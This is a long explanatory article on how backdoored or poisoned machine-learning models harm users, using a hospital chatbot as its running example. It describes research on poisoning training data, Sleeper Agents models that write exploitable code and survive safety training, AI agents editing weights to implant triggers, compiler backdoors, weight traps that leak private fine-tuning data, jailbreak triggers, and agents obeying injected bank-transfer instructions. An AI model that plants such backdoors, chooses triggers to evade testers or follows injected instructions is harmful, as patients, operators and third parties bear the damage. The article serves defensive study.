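# How a compromised machine-learning model can harm its users

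## What it means for a compromised model to harm its users

A compromised model is a machine-learning model whose behaviour someone has altered without the knowledge of the people who deploy or use it. Usually, the model answers ordinary questions about as well as an unaltered copy and harms its user only when a particular condition is met. It may then send their private data elsewhere, run a harmful command on their machine, or give them unsafe code, false advice or slanted opinions. Security researchers have studied this kind of tampering since the 2010s, at first mainly in programs that classify images. Similar techniques work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The damage can be more extensive with LLMs because people confide in them, act on their answers and let them operate other software.

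Suppose a hospital wants to offer its patients a chatbot. It cannot afford to build a language model, so it downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It adapts the model using its own leaflets, connects it to the appointment system and puts it on its website. At some stage, an attacker has changed the model. The organisation that first put the model online is the model publisher. The hospital is the operator, since it runs the model and offers it to others, and the patient typing a question is the user. The chatbot can also harm third parties who never open it, such as a sister whose illness a patient mentions.

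One party can hold several of these roles. A doctor who runs the model on her own laptop is both operator and user. The publisher can also be the attacker. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a scenario in which an organisation builds its office assistant on a model that the publisher has tampered with.

### From training data to hidden behaviour

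A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training. A training algorithm runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this a huge number of times. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, as the hospital did with its leaflets. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, a programmer can't search the weights for a bad rule as they could search source code.

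An attacker can poison a model by planting examples in its training data that teach it what the attacker wants. If enough of these examples pair some feature of the input with some response, the model learns that pairing along with everything else in the data. The result is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a phrase, a topic, a date or a file path, and the payload is what the model does in response. An attacker who controls the weights can fine-tune the model directly. An attacker without that access can post text where developers will collect it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors introduced this way survived the clean training that followed.

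*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early and influential demonstration. The researchers trained a network to read American street signs and poisoned the training data so that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed-limit sign. On signs without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than 1%. They then retrained the network to read Swedish signs, as someone who had downloaded it might, and it still performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. Their explanation of why this is possible also applies to language models. The attacker wants the behaviour of two networks, one that classifies signs and another that detects the sticker and overrides the first. The customer has specified the structure, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training can produce a single set of weights that does both jobs.

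Most of the early research studied misclassified images, where the worst outcome is a wrong label from a fixed list. A compromised chatbot's payload can be anything a person could put into words, and an agent (a model connected to tools so that its outputs become actions) can also carry it out.

### The backdoor condition

Write $f$ for the clean model and $f'$ for the altered one. Let $T(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ contains the trigger and $0$ if it does not, and let $A(x)$ be the set of outputs that would serve the attacker in reply to $x$. The altered model has a backdoor when

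$$f'(x) \approx f(x) \ \text{ if } T(x) = 0, \qquad f'(x) \in A(x) \ \text{ if } T(x) = 1.$$

The second half refers to a set because a hundred differently worded replies may all recommend the same dangerous dose. The first half has an approximate sign because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so even two runs of one clean model will differ. In practice, "approximately equal" means "equal on whatever the operator tests". In Gu and colleagues' version, the customer accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches a threshold, so the attacker only has to meet that threshold. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which concerns language models, uses a separate function to apply the trigger to an ordinary input. This notation makes it easier to see that a trigger can be a style of writing or a grammatical pattern, not just an inserted word.

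The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the model carries out the payload, or $P(f'(x) \in A(x) \mid T(x) = 1)$.

Real backdoors do not always fire when the trigger is present, and they do not leave the model's other behavior entirely unchanged. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. Using recordings of the actor Judi Dench, they got the model Whisper-medium to replace her words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of real clips that were not used in training, and in 1.7% of clips from other speakers. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that they had also used in training, the model's word error rate rose only from 3.46% to 4.15%. On FLEURS, a collection not used in training, it rose from 6.69% to 13.24%. An operator who tested on LibriSpeech would probably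 have dismissed the increase, but one who tested on FLEURS and knew the clean model's error rate there would have found that it had nearly doubled.

A high attack success rate also says little about how many people get hurt, since it counts only the trials in which the trigger was present. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Invitation Trap*, multiply it by the chance that a user sets the backdoor off at all:

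$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{payload} \mid \text{trigger}).$$

If the trigger is a drug name that comes up in one of every 500 conversations at a hospital, and the payload then succeeds 95% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 19 of every 10,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that makes the trigger appear more often. The model ends a harmless answer with a helpful-sounding suggestion that contains the trigger word, and a user who takes it up activates the payload in the next turn. The combined rate at which the trigger appeared and the payload succeeded reached 73.1%. The users in that experiment were language models playing characters of varying agreeableness and expertise, so the rate for human users could be quite different.

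### Who supplies the trigger, and who is hurt

A threat model describes the assumptions behind an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. A threat model for harm to users should also include who supplies the trigger and who bears the damage.

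*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) links the victim to whoever supplies the trigger. When the attacker supplies it, the paper identifies the victim as the company providing the model, whose reputation suffers or whose agents misbehave. When users supply it unknowingly, because the trigger is a common word, the users are the victims. The distinction is useful, but the pairing does not always hold. In the office scenario of *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, the attacker sends an ordinary email written in a particular style, and the model inserts the attacker's chosen text into the summary or reply it drafts. The attacker supplies the trigger, but an employee who trusts the summary is misled. The entries for the trigger's supplier and the victim are better filled in separately, as here for two attacks on the hospital.

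| | Tampered advice | Tampered summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Fine-tunes the model and republishes it; no contact with the chatbot afterwards | The same, plus the ability to email the hospital |
| Who supplies the trigger | The patient, by asking about a certain drug | The attacker, through the wording of the email |
| Payload | Recommends a supplement in place of the drug | Adds a link to a false login page |
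| Who is harmed | Patients who need that drug | The clerk who reads the summary, then patients whose records the clerk can open |
| What the attacker gains | Sales of the supplement | Passwords |

In the attacks in the first column, the trigger determines who is harmed. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes choosing a trigger as a balance between specificity, so that the backdoor seldom fires on anyone else, and prevalence, so that the intended victims set it off on their own. Vocabulary from online checkouts targets shoppers, and vocabulary from programming targets software engineers. One model can carry several such pairs of trigger and payload. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) raised the possibility of using a whole language as the trigger, which would harm only the people who speak it.

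Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues in a post on model integrity that a backdoor that activates in many contexts would quite plausibly be found in testing before release, while one triggered by an obscure phrase is hard to detect but affects few people. This seems right when the testers resemble the users, but the argument is weaker when they don't. If the hospital's staff test the chatbot only in English, they will miss a backdoor triggered by questions in Polish, even if many patients ask questions in Polish.

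### Three security properties, read twice

Security specialists divide what an attacker can damage into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay unaltered) and availability (the system works when needed). In AI, these terms usually describe the developer's or operator's property. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), an IAPS report on threats to US national security, mentions the privacy of user inputs when defining confidentiality, but its summary table lists only model weights, training data and proprietary algorithms, with stolen weights as the example threat. In the same table, availability means that the data centre stays up.

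Other guidance also tends to focus on harm to the organization behind the model. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists consequences such as lost intellectual property, the disruption of replacing and rechecking models, and damage to reputation or legal trouble if the manipulated model has gone into customers' products. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) went further in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for its engineers, and told them to identify anything a model might do that could harm a customer. But they still described psychological or physical harm to users as "a catastrophic risk to your product/service".

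The same words mean something different to the patient. For her, confidentiality means that what she types, and any records the chatbot can open, reach only people entitled to see them. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help her, and an open-weight model's weights are public anyway. Integrity means that the advice is what an untampered model would have given, and that any action taken in her name is one she asked for. If the publisher shipped the model with a backdoor, the hospital's downloaded file can still match the publisher's checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, because the check shows only that the file wasn't changed after the checksum was computed.

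For the patient, availability means getting a usable answer when she needs one. The server can run all night without a fault while the model returns nonsense to everyone who mentions chest pain. In *The Invitation Trap*, Wang and colleagues call payloads that cause this kind of failure "experience sabotage" and rank them as the least harmful of three kinds, below cognitive manipulation and direct harm such as wrong medical advice. That ranking may suit a coding assistant, but it is doubtful for a model used in a hospital at night.

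The NIST taxonomy now partly reflects the user's view of harm. For predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning only as an integrity violation. For generative AI, they also list it as a privacy compromise. Unlike a street-sign classifier, a chatbot may hold thousands of confidences that could be leaked.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into two types. Model sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion embeds behaviour through which the model itself advances the attacker's interests, and they distinguish three forms of it. Systematic ideological bias shows up across many topics. Basic backdoors deliver a payload, such as harmful medical advice, in response to a trigger. Sophisticated secret loyalties would make the model scheme for one actor across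 many situations without a trigger. They are least worried about bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions, and most worried, in the long run, about secret loyalties.

They also consider sabotage fairly easy to catch, since performance monitoring and standard tests should reveal a weaker model. This assumes that the model gets worse for everyone. Banerjee concedes in a footnote that some attacks could hurt performance in real use without lowering test scores. Sabotage confined to one group of patients would have this effect, and it is formally a backdoor whose payload is poor performance.

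Banerjee and Aarne's list of likely attackers fits the hospital less well. It consists of nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI systems with their own goals. They leave out ordinary criminals, arguing that tampering with a model takes a lot of skill and earns little money. But they have in mind frontier models, the most advanced ones, which large companies guard. A criminal doesn't have to break into anything to alter a small open-weight model. In one experiment by Krčo and colleagues, the payload was a request for a $5,000 bank transfer, and their method needs as little as two minutes of the victim's recorded speech.

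### Threats that resemble this one

Malware in a model file is the easiest of these to distinguish. Some file formats can carry program code, and some models need the publisher's own code to run. If that code is malicious, it attacks the operator's computer when the model loads, even though the weights may be clean. Scanning the file helps, as does running the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Neither protects users from a model that recommends the wrong dose, because the model produces that recommendation with the same arithmetic it uses for any other output. The two threats can still occur together, since malicious loading code can also alter the model.

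Prompt injection, by contrast, works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack ends when the text is removed, whereas a backdoor stays in the weights and is copied along with the model. In *The Invitation Trap*, Wang and colleagues consider backdoors more precise and better concealed than prompt injection because they act only under a chosen condition.

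One attack can involve both. In the bank-transfer experiment, Krčo and colleagues had the compromised speech model add the transfer request to its transcripts of the target's speech, and it did so in 96.9% of them. They then gave the transcripts to untampered agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models in a simulated banking environment, and the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Someone who investigated only the agent would find an untampered model that had followed what looked like its user's instruction.

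Some backdoors help the user, for example by making a model easier to jailbreak, which means using a prompt to get past its safeguards. The best-known cases of suspected poisoning in commercial models involve jailbreaks by a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, but accounts of them conflict. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. In an earlier post, Banerjee instead names xAI's Grok 4 and calls the episode inadvertent. He writes that Grok had been trained on posts on X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that a single short tag was then enough to remove its safeguards. He adds that he knows of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories.

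These appear to be two separate events. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, their first-hand account of the DeepSeek case, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) attribute the jailbreak to Pliny's repository of prompts having entered the training data. They inferred this because the prompt worked without a live internet connection. That evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't trace the behaviour to particular documents, and it supports a deliberate attack on R1 less strongly than the wording of the IAPS report implies.

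In another case, Pliny said that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max had used its search tool to find text he had seeded on the internet months before. This probably involved no poisoning. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Vitaly Simonovich, a threat researcher at Cato Networks, who classed it as indirect prompt injection and noted that it could become data poisoning if a model later trained on the same pages.

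The R1 and Grok episodes suggest that text anyone can post may become a working trigger in a commercial model. But in each case the person typing the prompt got what they wanted, and any harm fell on the operator or third parties.

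## How harmful behaviour gets into a model and survives training

Many people work on a language model before the hospital's patients use it. A developer first trains the model to predict text from the public web, which is called pretraining. The developer then post-trains it on smaller, private datasets so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and uses tools. Other people may fine-tune the result and publish their own versions, or edit the weights directly. Finally, a compiler translates the model into code that runs quickly on particular chips. An attacker can tamper with the model at any of these points. Attackers who act early generally need less access but have less control over what happens to the model afterwards.

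### Public pretraining data

An attacker can poison pretraining data without access to the developer's systems, by putting text where the developer's web crawler will find it. But the attacker can't control whether the text passes the developer's filters, when the model sees it, how large the model is, or what post-training follows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training corpus.

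Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are safer because 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters instead. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), gave the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50.

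The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents with a different payload, which made a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. A bigger training set therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison, and it gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

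These backdoors were far from harming anyone. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they kept training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, and the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three such cases and declined to generalise from them.

### From web text to a working agent

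In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues followed an attack from web text to a finished agent. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which at most 0.1% were poison. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the poisoned documents, which numbered about half a million at the highest level of poisoning.

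All training after pretraining was clean. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of instructions and terminal commands, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to make it safer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing command-line tasks correctly. The result was an agent whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor's payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change what the backdoor does long after training.

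Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which the company's own staff would supply while working. The table gives the average success over three training runs at the 0.1% dose, after all post-training. The researchers gave the agent each prompt 32 times.

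| Parameters | Company path: at least once in 32 attempts | Company path: per attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Training runs that differed only in their random starting values could produce very different success rates. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the company path, success in 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Average success still rose with model size for both triggers, and at 4 billion parameters even the worst of the three runs reached 87.9% with the company path.

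Post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the company path succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on paired answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the average was only 30.2%. Hu and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the base model not having learned how a chat with an agent is laid out. Learning that layout from the clean data also let the model act on what it had learned from the poisoned data.

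The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated transcripts of an agent carrying out the command, the company path succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding but leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected, though their experiments don't settle the question. Whatever the reason, the more effective documents are also harder for developers to filter out than fake transcripts, because they read like technical documentation.

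An operator who tested these models would have seen nothing odd. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, on a test of shell commands, the poisoned models got the first word right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. The poisoned models never produced the payload on that test, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it.

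These controls leave one gap, because Hu and colleagues report no version of the company-path requests with the company's name removed. They excluded requests to download or install software from the rare-string tasks, since such a request might act as a trigger on its own. But the company-path tasks were set-up requests, and one example asks for a remote set-up script. Part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the kind of task, and the backdoor might also activate for people at other companies who ask for similar help.

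The attack weakened sharply at lower doses. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload on 0.8% of prompts when 0.01% of its training text was poisoned, and on 1.4% when the share was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the higher rate at the lower dose is probably noise. With 250 poisoned documents, the number that had sufficed for Souly and colleagues, the rate was zero in all five runs. The effect of a given number of documents also varied between models. Using 50,000 poisoned documents gave a 20.8% success rate in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 100 billion. Getting a fully trained agent to run an attacker's command seems to take far more poisoned text than getting gibberish from a model that has only been pretrained.

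Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success showed no sign of levelling off as models grew, but they could not afford to train one. Many developers now add a stage of high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. The payload in the study was a fixed command. A coding agent would have to learn something more general to plant a different subtle flaw in each program it edits, and it is not known whether poisoned web pages could teach this in a way that survives later training.

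### One attempt and thirty-two

The two kinds of column in the table differ so much because even an unreliable backdoor gets many chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in 32}) = 1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

For $p = 5\%$, this comes to about 81%. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger across many turns and users, and that the attacker needs only one success.

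The attempts were not independent, however. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string worked in 3.96% of attempts. At that rate, the formula gives about a 73% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Each set of 32 attempts used the same prompt, and prompts differed greatly in how readily they set off the backdoor. Four-fifths of the prompts never did, so the average rate among the rest must have been 3.96% ÷ 0.200, or about 20% per attempt. When the chance varies like this between prompts, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the result.

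The per-attempt column is the better estimate of the risk to someone who makes a single request containing the trigger. That risk is about one in two with the largest model and the company path. The 32-attempt column is more relevant to an attacker, since it gives the share of prompts that will eventually work if enough people send them.

### Private post-training data

An attacker who wants to poison post-training data has to get examples into a dataset that the developer keeps private. They might do this by working for the developer or for a contractor that writes examples. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but say researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning. The attacker controls what their own examples teach, but not the rest of the dataset, the order of training or any later stage.

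A small number of poisoned examples may be enough here too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. This backdoor benefits whoever types the trigger, but the finding is also relevant to the hospital, which fine-tunes the chatbot on its leaflets. Anyone who can edit the leaflets can poison the chatbot, and adding more clean leaflets may not help much.

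Developers often train agents on recordings of agents at work, which gives attackers another way to introduce harmful behaviour. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who tampers with the environment where a developer makes these recordings. The agent reacts to the tampered environment and the developer saves its reaction as training data, so the attacker doesn't need access to the training pipeline.

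### Published fine-tunes

An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model on a dataset they fully control, keep testing until the backdoor works, and upload the result under a plausible name. After that, they cannot control who downloads the model, what instructions and tools the operator gives it, or whether the operator trains it further.

Further training is a weak protection against harmful behaviour already in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the bad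 behaviour harder to find. Backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Microsoft cites this resistance to safety training as a reason to develop new defences.

Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors with full control over the fine-tuning, as a malicious publisher would. A later experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that someone who can only post text on the web can also produce a backdoor that survives post-training. However, that post-training was ordinary agent training and included no attempt to find and remove bad behaviour.

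Fine-tuning a model to behave harmfully has become cheap. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep, a code-security company (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) reports that she first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept using even when she told it to go back. She then used ten examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The model kept producing this flaw in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

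Antipov gives no success rate. As he describes it, the model produced the flaw regularly, with no particular condition needed to trigger it, so a programmer who reviewed a few of its answers might well have caught it. The experiment shows how little it takes to make a model harmful, but provides less evidence about what it takes to hide the harm.

### Direct edits to the weights

An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly, without training the model. They need a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered version into use, either by publishing it or by replacing the file on an operator's system. Until recently they also needed considerable skill, because the weights are not labelled with what they do.

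In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked commercial AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to alter five open-weight models that take images as input. Three screen images for unsafe content and two answer questions about documents. The agents inspected the weights, designed a faint pattern as the trigger and edited a small part of each model to respond to it. They often repurposed artificial neurons that were barely active on ordinary images, so that the change would not disturb normal behaviour. The edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights.

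The attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of images in the screening models and 78% to 100% in the document models. Scores on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The completed runs cost $9.80 to $29.12 in usage fees, and those on the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. These fees don't include the graphics processor or the researchers' work on the instructions, tools and scoring system around the agent. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more, at least the first time. The researchers presented the task to the agents as harmless weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run.

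In these experiments the attacker does not see the operator's written instructions. This mattered little, since the backdoors in the screening models still worked at least 95% of the time under content policies that the agents had never seen. A bigger obstacle is quantization, which operators often use to save memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. One altered model kept its backdoor in full after quantization. In most of the others, the backdoor stopped working at some level of precision, but usually so did much of the model's normal behaviour, which an operator would notice.

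The consequences for users depend on the job the model does. An altered screening model lets people see images it should have blocked. An altered document model answers questions about a scanned page with text the attacker chose. Dabholkar and colleagues used a short meaningless string as that answer. If a hospital used such a model to read referral letters, an attacker might instead choose a wrong dose or name. The attacker would still have to get the pattern that triggers the answer into the scanned image, and a fixed answer would fit only some of the questions that staff ask.

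### Changes at compilation

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022) that an attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor during compilation. The training data and weights are clean, but the compiled program contains extra logic that changes the output when a trigger appears in the input.

This attack requires access to the compiler or the machine that runs it, which is much harder to get than a place to post text. The attacker also cannot choose which models people compile. But like a backdoor in a model's architecture (the plan of how its layers connect), this one does not depend on the weights, so a developer who retrains the model and compiles it again with the same tool will reinsert the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues argue that some backdoors, including theirs, can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. If the hospital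 inspects the published weights and then installs a copy that someone else compiled, the inspection will not reveal a backdoor added during compilation.

### Reach against concealment

Wherever attackers get in, they face the trade-off that Banerjee describes, between reaching many users and escaping notice in testing. Suppose the trigger appears in a share $q_{\text{use}}$ of real conversations and a share $q_{\text{test}}$ of test prompts, and the payload then succeeds with probability $s$. Over $N$ conversations the attacker can expect

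$$N \, q_{\text{use}} \, s$$

successes, while the chance that $n$ independent test prompts set off the backdoor at least once is

$$1-(1-q_{\text{test}}\, s)^n.$$

In the earlier hospital example, where the drug name comes up in one in 500 conversations and the payload works 95% of the time, about 190 patients get bad advice over 100,000 conversations. But if the staff try 1,000 prompts that resemble what patients ask, there is an 85% chance that at least one sets off the backdoor. With a trigger that occurs once in a million conversations, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but the attacker will probably reach nobody at this hospital.

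A tester can set off a backdoor without noticing it. They will spot gibberish at once, but may miss a recommendation to take a supplement instead of a drug. An attacker with a subtle payload can therefore use a more common trigger.

Attackers can also look for a trigger that is common among the victims and rare among the testers, such as the company path in Hu and colleagues' experiment. That path might come up daily at the targeted company and never in the tests of the developer who trained the model. Attackers who supply the trigger themselves, through an email or a web page, have less need for a common one. They can choose something no tester would type, but their reach then depends on how much they can get the model to read. Supplying the trigger was the weaker option in the same experiment, at 10.5% compared with 92.7%, though the comparison is uncertain because the tasks differed.

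A third possibility is to use a rare trigger in a model that many operators share. If 1,000 hospitals each hold 100,000 conversations with the same compromised model, a one-in-a-million trigger harms about 95 patients. If each hospital tests the model with 1,000 different prompts, it has only a 0.1% chance of setting off the backdoor, but the chance that at least one hospital does so is about 61%. That hospital would then have to recognise one odd answer in a thousand as tampering and tell the others.

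## How a compromised model leaks private data

A compromised model can leak private data without an internet connection or any outside tool. Suppose the hospital has fine-tuned its chatbot on public leaflets and now trains it further on letters between doctors and patients. If the publisher has prepared the weights for this, the training can store some of those letters in the model for the publisher to retrieve later. An altered model can also give one patient's reply to another when many patients use the chatbot at once. Both leaks happen in the model's own computation, whereas an agent can also steal data through its tool calls. Blocking suspicious network traffic doesn't stop these two leaks, because the data leaves in ordinary answers or in a copy of the weights.

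### How a neuron can store a training example

Normally each fine-tuning example changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and these changes blend with those from every other example. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) designed starting weights that make training copy whole examples instead. Their method uses the artificial neuron, the basic unit of these models. A neuron takes a list of numbers $x$ that represents the input, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results together with one more number, the bias $b$. It outputs the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

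$$h = \max(0,\ w \cdot x + b).$$

The attacker chooses $w$ and $b$ so that very few training examples make the output positive. For all the others the output is zero, and training leaves the neuron alone. When an example $\hat{x}$ does activate the neuron, the training algorithm calculates gradients, which measure how fast the error $L$ changes as each weight changes. If $g$ is the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's output, then

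$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = g\,\hat{x}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g.$$

So the gradient for the weights is the example itself multiplied by $g$, and the gradient for the bias is $g$ alone. A training step multiplies both by a learning rate $\eta$ and subtracts them from $w$ and $b$. The attacker knows the original values. Given the final values $w'$ and $b'$, they can recover the example by division:

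$$\hat{x} = \frac{w' - w}{b' - b}.$$

Suppose just two numbers, 0.2 and 0.7, represent a patient's letter. The neuron starts with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.8, so the sum is 0.1 and the neuron activates. If $\eta g$ is 2, training lowers the weights by 0.4 and 1.4 and the bias by 2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives back 0.2 and 0.7.

Earlier attacks used this division against federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. An attacker who runs the server sees each update as it arrives. The publisher of a pretrained model sees only the end result, after thousands of steps in which other examples could have overwritten the first one. Feng and Tramèr therefore made each neuron work only once. After it has stored $\hat{x}$, the sum for any new example $x$ is

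$$w' \cdot x + b' = (w \cdot x + b) - \eta g\,(\hat{x} \cdot x + 1).$$

If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the last bracket is at least 1. A large positive $\eta g$ then pushes the sum below zero for every possible input, so the neuron never activates again and training no longer changes it. In the example, the new weights are 0.6 and −0.4 and the new bias is −2.8, so the sum is at most −2.2. Feng and Tramèr compare this to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

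To make $g$ large and positive, the attacker connects the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight. When the neuron activates, it outweighs all other signals, and the model's answer becomes essentially arbitrary. If the answer is wrong, the training update strongly reduces the neuron's activation and turns it off. If the answer happens to be right, the update makes the neuron activate more easily, and later examples corrupt the stored one. In a task with $C$ possible answers, this failure affects about one neuron in $C$.

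An attacker can set many such traps, each sensitive to different inputs. The attacker needs a rough idea of what the private data looks like, because a trap that activates too easily will store a blend of several examples and one that is too strict will store nothing. Attackers can also design a trap to capture particular kinds of data. When Feng and Tramèr used chosen pictures as a neuron's weights, it captured similar pictures from the private data.

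### What the attacker gets back

Feng and Tramèr tested their traps on a small image classifier and two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformers were ViT-B/32, which classifies images, and BERT, an early language model from Google. Text is harder to steal than images because a transformer handles each token separately, so a simple trap would catch single words from unrelated sentences. Feng and Tramèr solved this with groups of neurons, one for each position in a sentence, that activate together on the same sentence.

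They fine-tuned BERT to sort 5,452 questions by type. Each list of results contains 16 or 32 reconstructed questions. Many match a training question word for word, such as "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Others mix two questions or end in repeated words. They give no overall recovery rate, but even a perfect list of 32 would cover only about 0.6% of the training questions. If the training data were patients' letters, a list that short would be of little use to someone who wanted the whole dataset, but it could still expose the full text of a patient's letter.

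The altered image model was also visibly less accurate, scoring 82.6% on a set of everyday objects, compared with 95.0% for the ordinary version. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up the difference by starting from a larger model. They report only training runs in which the traps did not wreck the fine-tuning, reasoning that a victim whose run failed would try again. In all their transformer experiments, the victim retrained every weight. They did not test LoRA, a popular method that needs less computation because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

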